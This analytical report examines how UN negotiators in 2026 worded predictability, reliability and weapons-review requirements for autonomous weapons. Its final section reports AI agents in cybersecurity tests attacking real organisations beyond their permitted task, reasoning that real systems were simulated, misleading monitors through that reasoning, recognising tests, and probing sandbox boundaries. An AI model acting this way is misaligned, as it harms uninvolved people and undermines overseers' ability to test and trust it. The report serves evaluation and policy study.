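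The December text also weakened the language on legal review. Principle (e) had used "must", but the December text lists reviews and testing among the things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), an account of an online meeting in January, includes the complaint that reviews and testing had become recommendations. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the GGE in its statement *Box IV* (2026) to delete the phrase about additional legal obligations so that the measures could become requirements in a binding instrument.

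### The four terms return

By July 2026 all four terms were back, in paragraph 39(c) of the draft final report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed this. In the ICRC's view, the paragraph and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects together put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

The ICRC considered the draft good enough to start treaty negotiations, but proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would make forecasts easier, because such objects rarely stop being lawful targets while a weapon is searching for them. Earlier rolling texts had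 contained a similar restriction.

Campaigners have linked predictability to human control for longer than states have. In treaty proposals published in 2020, Human Rights Watch listed predictability and reliability among the technical components of "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 preferred to require explicability.

In den Bosch suggested further changes in August, before the last session, and circulated a revised report on 3 September. The table compares the drafts.

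| Draft | Predictability | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Users can "adequately" anticipate effects; none of the four terms | "Realistic simulations" of use in operational environments |
| July 2026 | Functions "adequately predictable and reliable", plus traceability and explainability | "Realistic and variable operational environments" |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | All four terms, without "adequately"; effects must be predictable too | Simulations, without "realistic" or "variable" |
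| 3 September 2026 | "Adequately" reliable; also predictable and traceable; "explainable" removed | Simulations, apparently "realistic" again |

In the December text and the September drafts, all of this was something that states "should" do.

### Adequately, sufficiently or as far as feasible

The GGE's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. All quotations from the session come from the UN's automatic transcripts. These are not official records and contain obvious errors, such as "laws" for "LAWS", but they show how delegates argued.

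According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September, In den Bosch said he had removed the adverb because he considered it ambiguous. He had also noticed that earlier versions required a weapon's operation to be predictable but not its effects. Adding the effects improved the paragraph, since the law is concerned with what a weapon does to people and objects, but without the adverb the requirement was impossible to meet if read literally.

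Türkiye objected at once. "Absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems," its delegate said, adding that such predictability could not be guaranteed for any complex system, with or without a human operator. Türkiye asked for a qualifier, either "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible", and said that Norway, France and Singapore had made similar proposals.

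That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Singapore and Japan supported the French proposal for "adequately" or "sufficiently", and the United Kingdom suggested "sufficiently". Australia explained what the adverb should refer to, saying that a weapon should be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment", so that its functioning and effects comply with IHL.

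Spain supported the version without an adverb, and Panama said a very large number of states wanted to keep it unchanged. But the next day Pakistan, one of the strongest supporters of the four terms, said it was "not seeking absolute predictability" and was open to a qualifier.

Türkiye's three qualifiers set different standards, although Türkiye treated them as interchangeable. "Sufficiently" refers to a need, such as a commander's need to know what a munition will strike, while "to the extent feasible" refers to what engineers can achieve. If nobody can build a better seeker than the radar munition's, the munition is as predictable as feasible over any area, but it may be sufficiently predictable only where there are few civilian emitters. A qualifier based on feasibility would therefore let a state field an insufficiently predictable weapon if nobody could build a more predictable one.

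The United Arab Emirates supported an "appropriate level" of predictability and reliability but questioned the standard itself, pointing out that the GGE had no agreed technical or legal definition of predictability, traceability or explainability. It argued that states should therefore not treat them as absolute or uniform technical requirements. Singapore cited these doubts as a reason to restore the word "adequately". That word makes the requirement possible to meet, but it doesn't resolve the doubts because each state still decides what meets the requirement.

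### Whether the terms mean anything in law

The United Kingdom made the legal objection most carefully. Its delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meanings, although engineers use the terms widely and they appear in national and international statements on responsible AI. The delegation was especially concerned about "traceable" because other delegates had linked the word to accountability, as if it meant tracing a strike to the person responsible instead of reconstructing how a system reached its output. The United Kingdom thought the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability.

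Russia went further, saying it did not understand what the concepts meant or how states would apply them. It said that a text which merely mentioned them would be a problem for its delegation, but it offered to work on definitions.

The United States proposed wording that would have states test weapons "to assess the reliability" of their functions, including identification, selection and engagement. The proposal would remove the words "predictable", "traceable" and "explainable". The US delegate argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and wanted the paragraph tied to the rules on attacks.

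The American position is closer to the predictability requirement than it sounds. Its wording would still have states ensure that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, and Directive 3000.09 already addresses whether a weapon will function as anticipated. Its weakness is choosing to test reliability, because a weapon can be reliable on average and still unpredictable in any single launch.

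On the other side, Pakistan gave the fullest explanation of why the text needed all four terms. Elsewhere, the draft requires people to judge whether using a weapon would be lawful, based on its anticipated effects. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). Other paragraphs call for investigations and individual accountability, which Pakistan considered impossible without traceability and explainability. It called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

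Mexico, Peru and Spain also wanted to keep the terms. Mexico regarded them as a foundation for meaningful human control, and Spain called them cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Ukraine, which was at war, made the practical argument that any responsible user of an autonomous weapon wants it to be reliable and predictable. The Ukrainian delegate said the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense".

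The British point is correct but does not justify deleting the terms. Treaties often use technical words and define them, as the landmine protocol does for self-destruction. In Geneva, however, delegates had negotiated the words for years without agreeing on definitions. On 3 September, a day before the deadline, a representative of Nottingham University proposed defining reliability as the probability that a system functions correctly, and predictability as "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. The second definition is a useful start because it ties predictability to conditions, but the word "reliably" leaves open how often the forecast has to be right.

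### Spreading the substance through the text

Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that IHL does not contain a separate requirement of predictability, but that the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality depend on people being able to foresee an attack's effects. To get around the dispute, they suggested it would be more useful to write these substantive requirements into the relevant paragraphs than to condense them "as labels into a single subparagraph".

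The text already covered much of the content of the four terms. Its ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate is a rule on predictability. Its paragraphs on testing and biased data concern reliability, and the duty to ensure that users can understand a weapon covers much of explainability. The main gap was traceability, which a proposed sentence would fill by saying that states should keep records "such as operational logs" sufficient to review how a weapon functioned. With that sentence added, most of the terms' content would remain even if the GGE failed to agree on the terms themselves.

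This seems the best proposal of the session, because an investigator can check whether a munition transmits a log, while experts may never agree on whether it is "traceable". Liivoja, whose institute took part in the statement, has made the same general argument about undefined labels.

In den Bosch presented a different compromise on the morning of 3 September. His draft restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". It moved "predictable" to later in the sentence, next to "traceable" and without a qualifier, and dropped "explainable", the one term that the United Kingdom had wanted to keep. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had added clarification of what the concepts meant and required.

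The dispute continued that afternoon despite the compromise. Türkiye wanted a qualifier before "predictable" as well. The United States said it preferred to delete the subparagraph but was willing to work on it. Israel supported deleting it, mainly because of "traceable", and said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to IHL.

Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru opposed deletion. The Swiss delegate asked how a state that cannot predict the effects of its weapons could comply with IHL, for example when it assesses collateral damage. Ireland wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that "our successors" could carry them forward. Several of these states, as well as Chile and Stop Killer Robots, regretted the loss of "explainable". In den Bosch set the paragraph aside for further work while six delegations were still waiting to speak.

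### Realistic tests and material changes

The drafts also changed what states should test. In den Bosch removed "realistic" from "realistic simulations" in August because he thought it unclear what would count as realistic. He said the paragraph concentrated on simulation because delegates did not want the battlefield to become a testing ground.

Australia asked to restore the word "realistic", because realistic simulations give users confidence in a system. Mexico argued that tests should reflect how unpredictable combat is. Ukraine said a realistic simulation had to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom wanted states to use simulations only "when necessary", since other methods may sometimes establish how a weapon will perform.

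The ICRC proposed wording based on representativeness, which Mexico and Singapore supported. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security similarly suggested testing in "representative and anticipated operational environments". They warned that deleting the word "variable" would allow a state to test in a few environments that do not match where it will use the weapon.

"Representative" is the better word, because a realistic simulation can still mislead. Realistic simulations of flights over inland terrain, for example, would not show how the radar munition behaves near a port. Testers can roughly check representativeness by comparing the mix of conditions in their trials with the mix they expect in operations. By 3 September Russia was proposing "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments", and the word "expected" would at least tie the tests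 to a planned use.

Delegates also disagreed about which modifications should lead to another legal review. The December text covered changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September, "substantial" had replaced "significant". The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep this threshold so that minor changes would not automatically trigger a review, while Mexico and Belgium had concerns about it. The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to lawyers who review weapons, and Mozambique thought that word was clearer. In den Bosch adopted "material" throughout the draft of 3 September, but nobody defined it, so a state could still treat retraining a neural network as immaterial.

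Even after this change, the British delegate found the paragraph badly worded because it would have states check whether a modification complies with IHL. A modification cannot comply with IHL by itself, so states should check whether forces can still use the modified weapon lawfully.

The United States rejected the paragraph but offered a replacement that avoids this mistake. Under the US text, states should review a modification if it could make any use of the weapon unlawful, or "could substantially change the circumstances" in which forces may lawfully use it. Brazil thought the idea might offer a way forward. An advantage of the text is that it links the new review to the context of use that the lawyers approved. If retraining might make a munition confuse water trucks with tanks, the state would have to consider whether it can still use the munition on roads that water trucks use. Because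 the text says "could", it would require this review before anyone has confirmed that the munition confuses the two. Russia wanted no separate rule on modifications because, in its view, the general duty to review already covers them.

### How firmly states must review

The wording on reviews of new weapons changed from "should" in December to "must" in the version of 3 September. The September version adds the condition that states conduct reviews "in accordance with their obligations under applicable international law". Parties to Additional Protocol I have such an obligation under Article 36, but the sentence may require nothing of other states.

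Türkiye still objected to the paragraph because the phrase "study, development, acquisition or adoption" came from Article 36, part of a treaty it had not joined. The United States wanted to delete "must" from the draft of 3 September. It had earlier asked the GGE to add "new" before the weapons to be reviewed, and to save time by returning to principle (e).

Ukraine answered that membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to practice, since some states outside it have effective review procedures and some parties have none. This matches the known counts. Ukraine's delegate described weapons review as an "emerging standard of international law" that the text could help to develop. That is optimistic, given how few states are known to review weapons, but it explains why the verb mattered to both sides. A state that rejects a customary duty to review would not want a consensus document that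 others could later cite as evidence of one.

Türkiye put this concern on record on 4 September, a few hours before the GGE adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, it joined the consensus on the understanding that:

- the elements create no new legal obligations and do not expand existing ones;
- every "must", including the one on legal reviews, applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations;
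- accepting the text does not mean accepting that it reflects customary law;
- nothing in the report requires a state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

Türkiye added that the GGE's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The last understanding in its list would also make outside checks difficult. The drafts encourage states to share review practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy, and the United Kingdom saw particular value in this. But a foreign expert who has not seen the software or training data has little basis for judging whether a weapon is adequately reliable.

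### The report of 4 September

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus that evening. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it among the session's papers as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegates did the last drafting in informal meetings, so the open debates do not show the final wording on predictability and testing. The draft of 3 September is the last version that delegates discussed paragraph by paragraph in open session, and the adopted paragraph may differ from it. Paragraph numbers are unreliable for tracking the changes because the duty to review weapons moved from paragraph 39 on 2 September to paragraph 38 on 3 September and paragraph 37 on 4 September.

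In the record of the last day, Türkiye's statement refers to legal reviews in paragraph 37 and lists that paragraph among those that use "must". The duty to conduct reviews therefore appears to have stayed mandatory, within the limits of each state's own obligations.

The best evidence on testing and predictability is a summary that In den Bosch gave the following week to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties held about every five years. In the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes a broad range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. He doesn't mention predictability by name, though the report may still use the word, since he was summarising more than 20 paragraphs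 in a few sentences. His summary suggests that understanding and anticipation had become the ideas on which states could agree.

Austria told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations. It said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. One was an instruction to states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch had removed it because some states rejected the treaty-like verb "shall" and "should" risked weakening existing law.

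### A test or a label

To test a weapon for predictability, a reviewer needs to know what to forecast, in which conditions, how accurate the forecast has to be, and how much evidence is enough. The September drafts help with the first two by covering a weapon's effects as well as its operation, and by tying testing to operational environments. They give no guidance on the accuracy or amount of evidence required.

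Suppose two states buy the same radar munition, which mistakes one civilian emitter in 100 for a military radar, and plan to use it in an area with 200 civilian emitters. One state accepts this error rate as adequate, while the other rejects the munition because an operation would have an 87 per cent chance of attacking at least one civilian emitter. Both could say that they had followed the draft of 3 September, because "adequately reliable" has no agreed technical meaning.

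The proposed ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit would be more useful here. The first state can anticipate the effects because it knows the error rate, but it would struggle to argue that it can limit them as the law requires. The Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb failed for the same reason, since their spread was known but far too wide. The ban still sets no numerical limit, but a court or another government could apply it to the facts of an attack.

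The word "predictable" would matter when nobody knows the error rate. A state that had never tested its munition near ships could hardly claim to predict how the munition would behave in a port. Requiring predictability gives that state's own lawyers a reason to ask for the missing trials, but they may not be able to insist, because predictability is only something that states "should" ensure.

Some of the other measures are closer to testable requirements. An engineer can check whether a munition has a time limit, a boundary and a way to switch it off, much as an inspector can count the submunitions in a shell, and could check an operational log just as easily. Negotiators could make the adverbs more useful, without setting one failure rate for all weapons, by requiring each state to record the rate it accepts for each approved use and the evidence that the weapon meets it. States would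 still choose different rates, but a minister, a parliament or a buyer could see what "adequately" had meant in a particular case.

### The Review Conference and the new mandate

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the set of elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to go further and negotiate an instrument on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. Austria warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle none of the outstanding issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

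The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November 2026, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that Russian objections prevented agreement on treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States and Russia as reluctant to accept binding rules, although most states favoured them.

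The parties agreed on a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. Under the previous mandate, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) could only formulate elements of an instrument. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) gives more weight to the states' agreement to continue talks at all. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the experts will work on the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding.

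Whether the text is binding will affect its wording. States that expect a political declaration may accept "predictable" without a definition, because nobody could hold them to it. If they expect a treaty, they have more reason to insist on a definition or to remove the word. Because decisions require consensus, any state that wanted to delete the paragraph in September can also block it again.

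## Whether general-purpose AI can be tested as weapons are

The experts who will work on the Geneva text until 2028 are writing about weapons, which armed forces buy for a known purpose. By contrast, a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, performs many kinds of task that its developer did not fix in advance. The same model may write software and summarise medical research. Many models also work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser.

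A weapons review makes several assumptions about the system under review. The table compares how well they hold for the radar munition in the earlier examples and for a general-purpose model.

| Assumption | Radar munition | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Attacks listed radars in a set area | Users can give it a new task at any time |
| Fixed version | Holds between software updates | Holds for the model, but not for its tools, instructions and memory |
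| Countable failures | Each wrong attack is one event | Easy for questions with one right answer, hard for long tasks |
| Representative tests | Possible for a narrow use | Nobody can list the conditions of use |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | Holds if the conditions match | Doubtful, because models can often recognise a test |

### Tests that reached real systems

Much of the evidence on these assumptions comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026. In July, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents that it had found by searching 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published a longer analysis. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration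 error had left the connection open. The models then entered the systems of real organisations:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had nearly the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked the same company.
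- An internal research model broke into one outside system and stopped after recognising that its target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system after its own task had become impossible. It had tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that staff ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious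 code accepted into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic first explained its own incidents as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew this explanation in September. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read it as evidence of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue the task. It also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from the model's own account.

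### A stated use

The developer of a general-purpose model can't describe its normal use as precisely as a weapons maker can, but can study what people do with it. UK AISI, for example, has studied which tasks AI agents perform by analysing 177,000 tools made for them. A survey like this gives a fair idea of expected use but goes out of date as people find new uses.

A weapon's crew follows the conditions on its use, but an AI agent's operator gives many of those conditions to the model as written instructions. Reviewers therefore have to test whether the model follows them.

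Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 by replaying the incident from several points with small changes. In the unmodified replays, the model acted against the real company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference. When the researchers added a banner stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real all along but had treated attacking it as permitted. The original instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack, and a clear condition on use would probably have prevented the incident.

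### Predicting success on new tasks

If nobody can list a model's tasks in advance, testers could try to predict which new tasks it will succeed at. The 2023 paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* made this a research aim. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a method for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

Zhou and colleagues start from the weakness of average scores. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a well-known American mathematics competition, but this figure gives the same forecast for the easiest question and the hardest. The identical hit rates of the imaginary weapons A and B had the same weakness, because they did not show the effect of snow. Zhou and colleagues therefore record the features of each question that may affect whether a model answers it correctly, as snow affected whether the weapons hit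 their targets.

The researchers wrote 18 rating scales. Eleven cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. Ratings run from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to "5+". A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with human ones. They then used 15 language models' results on these questions to estimate each model's ability on every scale.

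Suppose, in a simplified example with four scales, that a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is only 2. The same comparison also explains the failure. For more accurate forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model, which they call an assessor, on the ratings. It predicted results on individual questions better than two kinds of assessor that did not use the ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

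For general-purpose AI, this is the closest thing to an approved context of use. A developer could limit a model to tasks whose demands are within its abilities and have it decline the rest. The 15 models are now old, but the scales have no upper limit, so researchers can apply the method to newer ones.

Zhou and colleagues call their method "comprehensive" in a passage quoted by Cambridge Judge Business School. This is too strong, because the method covers questions that testers can mark, not long tasks in which an agent decides what to do next. It also predicts what a model *can* do, while the incidents of 2026 depended on what models *would* do. Mythos 5 had more than enough ability to complete its attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for tendencies that affect safety, but those would require a different kind of evidence.

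### A fixed version

Developers normally keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged while people use it. In this respect, a general-purpose model is easier to review than a munition that learns during its mission. But a reviewer also needs to hold computing power and safety filters constant. UK AISI found that giving agents more computing power changes both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Anthropic calculated that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the company's three main incidents, but testers normally switch such filters off to measure what a model can do. They are therefore testing a different system from the finished product.

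An agent's memory also changes as it works. When a long task produces more text than the model can process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) questioned Mythos 5 at different points in the task for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, UK AISI's full study of its incident. The later in the task they asked, the more often the model answered that the person it was attacking was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Even though the weights stayed the same, a test of the first hour would not have shown how the model would behave in the tenth.

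A new version of a model can behave differently in ways that the developer's own tests do not clearly show. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse in Anthropic's tests of conduct, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct.

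A rule that requires a new weapons review after a "material" change has the same weakness, because it works only if someone can tell that the change was material. Anthropic misjudged the difference between the two versions even though it had both of them and a set of tests.

### Countable failures

Failures are harder to count in a long agent run than in a set of answers to mathematics questions. The agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, and someone has to decide which of their many actions were failures.

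Järviniemi and colleagues dealt with this by dividing an attack into stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. They gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the outsider was not a permitted target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver the code and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

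| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
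| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 completed the same number of attacks, but the result for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring. It mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not going further, so it might continue where an attack is easier. A reviewer who saw only the count would treat the two models alike.

Testers also have to find the failures. Anthropic's first search missed a group of runs that turned out to have had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' work. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed instead of a person. The search found no other case as serious.

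A model's written reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The reasoning had described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor had treated this as true. A failure count based on the full record would have been far too low.

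Even when failures are counted correctly, a poorly chosen denominator can make the failure rate misleading, as the Patriot's record showed. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million records, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Neither figure is Mythos 5's overall failure rate, because the first includes a huge amount of work in which such an attack could hardly have happened, and the second comes from a test designed to provoke one.

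### How consistently agents behave

A munition with fixed software should respond the same way to the same signal, but an AI agent can start from the same point and do something different each time. In UK AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs and stayed within its task in the other 34.

One good result can therefore be luck. Anthropic's internal research model ended its attack when it recognised that its target was real. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed away in only about 5.5 per cent of the replays and continued the attack in the rest. Investigators who read only the original record would have been much too optimistic about how reliably the model stops. Mythos 5.1 did best of the nine models the researchers tried, backing away in about 14 per cent of replays.

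Järviniemi and colleagues tested another kind of consistency, between what a model says and what it does. They cut the record of UK AISI's most serious run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. In some replays, the model continued its task for up to 50 steps. In others, the researchers asked it about the situation. A simulator supplied all the responses to the model, so the replays could not affect anyone.

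After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

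Every model in this experiment except Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in circumstances where it answered, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid, such as treating a file for AI coding tools as proof that the project's owner was an AI. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

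A model's answers about its own conduct are therefore weak evidence for predicting what it will do. This is a loss for reviewers, because the ability to answer questions seemed to be an advantage of language models over munitions. An explanation helps people predict a weapon's behaviour when it describes what causes that behaviour, which the explanations in these experiments often failed to do.

### Representative tests

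Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and had no permitted solution. The munition example had a similar gap, since testers worked inland and never flew near a ship. Those testers could have found the omission by checking a map of the planned operation, but developers of a general-purpose model have no equivalent overview of the situations it will face. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of a model's behavior in use.

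The number of trials is a smaller obstacle. A developer can run thousands of short tasks at once and can often draw them from records of real use, which no army has before a war. A long run takes 10 to 34 hours, so 299 of them would take about 3,000 to 10,000 hours of an agent's time, but these can also run at the same time. But records of past use leave out whatever people have not yet tried, which may include the dangerous cases.

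Results also vary greatly between tests. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33 per cent of runs in Anthropic's simulation, but it tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 per cent of UK AISI's runs. The two tests measured different things, and Anthropic's used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad conduct. Still, a reviewer who had only one of these figures would view the model very differently depending on which one it was.

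The ranking of models also changes from one kind of task to another. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 per cent of runs, more than any other model, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. Yet Sonnet 4.6 had behaved far better than Mythos 5 in the cybersecurity simulation. A good result in one field is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in another, which makes it hard to approve a model for general use after testing it on a few kinds of task.

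General-purpose models also face opponents who choose the conditions. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated attack that can defeat the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. More random trials would not reveal this weakness, just as they would not reveal one that an enemy finds by studying a munition.

### Whether models behave the same when tested

The M85 bomblet performed better in tests than in Lebanon because the conditions differed. A general-purpose model can also change its behavior in response to the test itself. It was trained on a lot of text about AI and may detect that a message looks artificial or that a task resembles a known kind of exercise.

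Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never acts harmfully in those, but acts harmfully in one in ten of the tasks it does not classify as tests. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, its failure rate in use will be 10 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind will make the testers more confident in the 1 per cent figure without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

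The evidence does not show how large this effect is in practice, but there is good reason to worry about it. In UK AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's newer models mentioned this possibility much more often and behaved much better. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models have improved or are better at recognising the test. UK AISI has the same doubt about an earlier result, in which neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

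A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 per cent of UK AISI's simulated runs, so its 32 per cent attack rate is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation, every run with severe harm also included reasoning that the situation was fake in some way.

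UK AISI recommends treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that mistakes a real system for a simulated one can do so again in use. In the incidents, Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated and then attacked them, which makes it hard for a developer to defend dismissing such results as artificial.

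Testers can try to make exercises more realistic, but this may become harder as models improve. In April 2026, UK AISI put an agent in a closed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. Limits outside the model don't have this problem. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned, regardless of how the models behaved.

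### General-purpose models in targeting

The armed forces could also put a general-purpose model inside a weapon or use it to choose targets. Whether Article 36 then requires a review depends on what the model is used for. On Buchan's reading of "means of warfare", a language model that reads intercepted messages and proposes people to attack would need a review, as Lavender does.

It is harder to say when the duty to review begins. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes "new", and needs another review, after a material change. A state has to review software that defends its networks again if it modifies the software to pursue an enemy onto the enemy's networks, but it doesn't have to review a drone again after making it lighter to save fuel. Engineers alter something in both examples, whereas a user can give a general-purpose model a new job with one sentence. An analyst who has used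 a model to translate captured documents could ask it to rank the people named in them as targets, without anyone modifying the software.

The better reading of Article 36 is that giving a system a new task itself requires a review, because the article concerns how a state will use the system. But the lawyers will learn of the new task only if the armed forces record or block requests for such tasks. A review procedure that begins with a purchase or an engineering change would not catch the new use.

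The gap is larger in the United States, where a model that runs on a separate computer and proposes targets may not count as a weapon or part of a weapon system, in which case it needs no legal review. If an operator then selects each target, the weapon that strikes it is also exempt from senior approval. American forces could therefore rely heavily on a model's judgement without either the legal review or the senior approval process examining it.

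The GGE's loose wording about components "operating together" might bring more of these models under review. Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the earlier drafts would not have covered the station. Sari adds that it is unclear whether states intended the new wording to extend Article 36 to equipment that merely may contribute to an attack. A general-purpose model can contribute to almost anything, so on a literal reading nearly every model connected to a weapons network would need a review, which is more than any national procedure could handle. A test based on what the model does in targeting is more practical.

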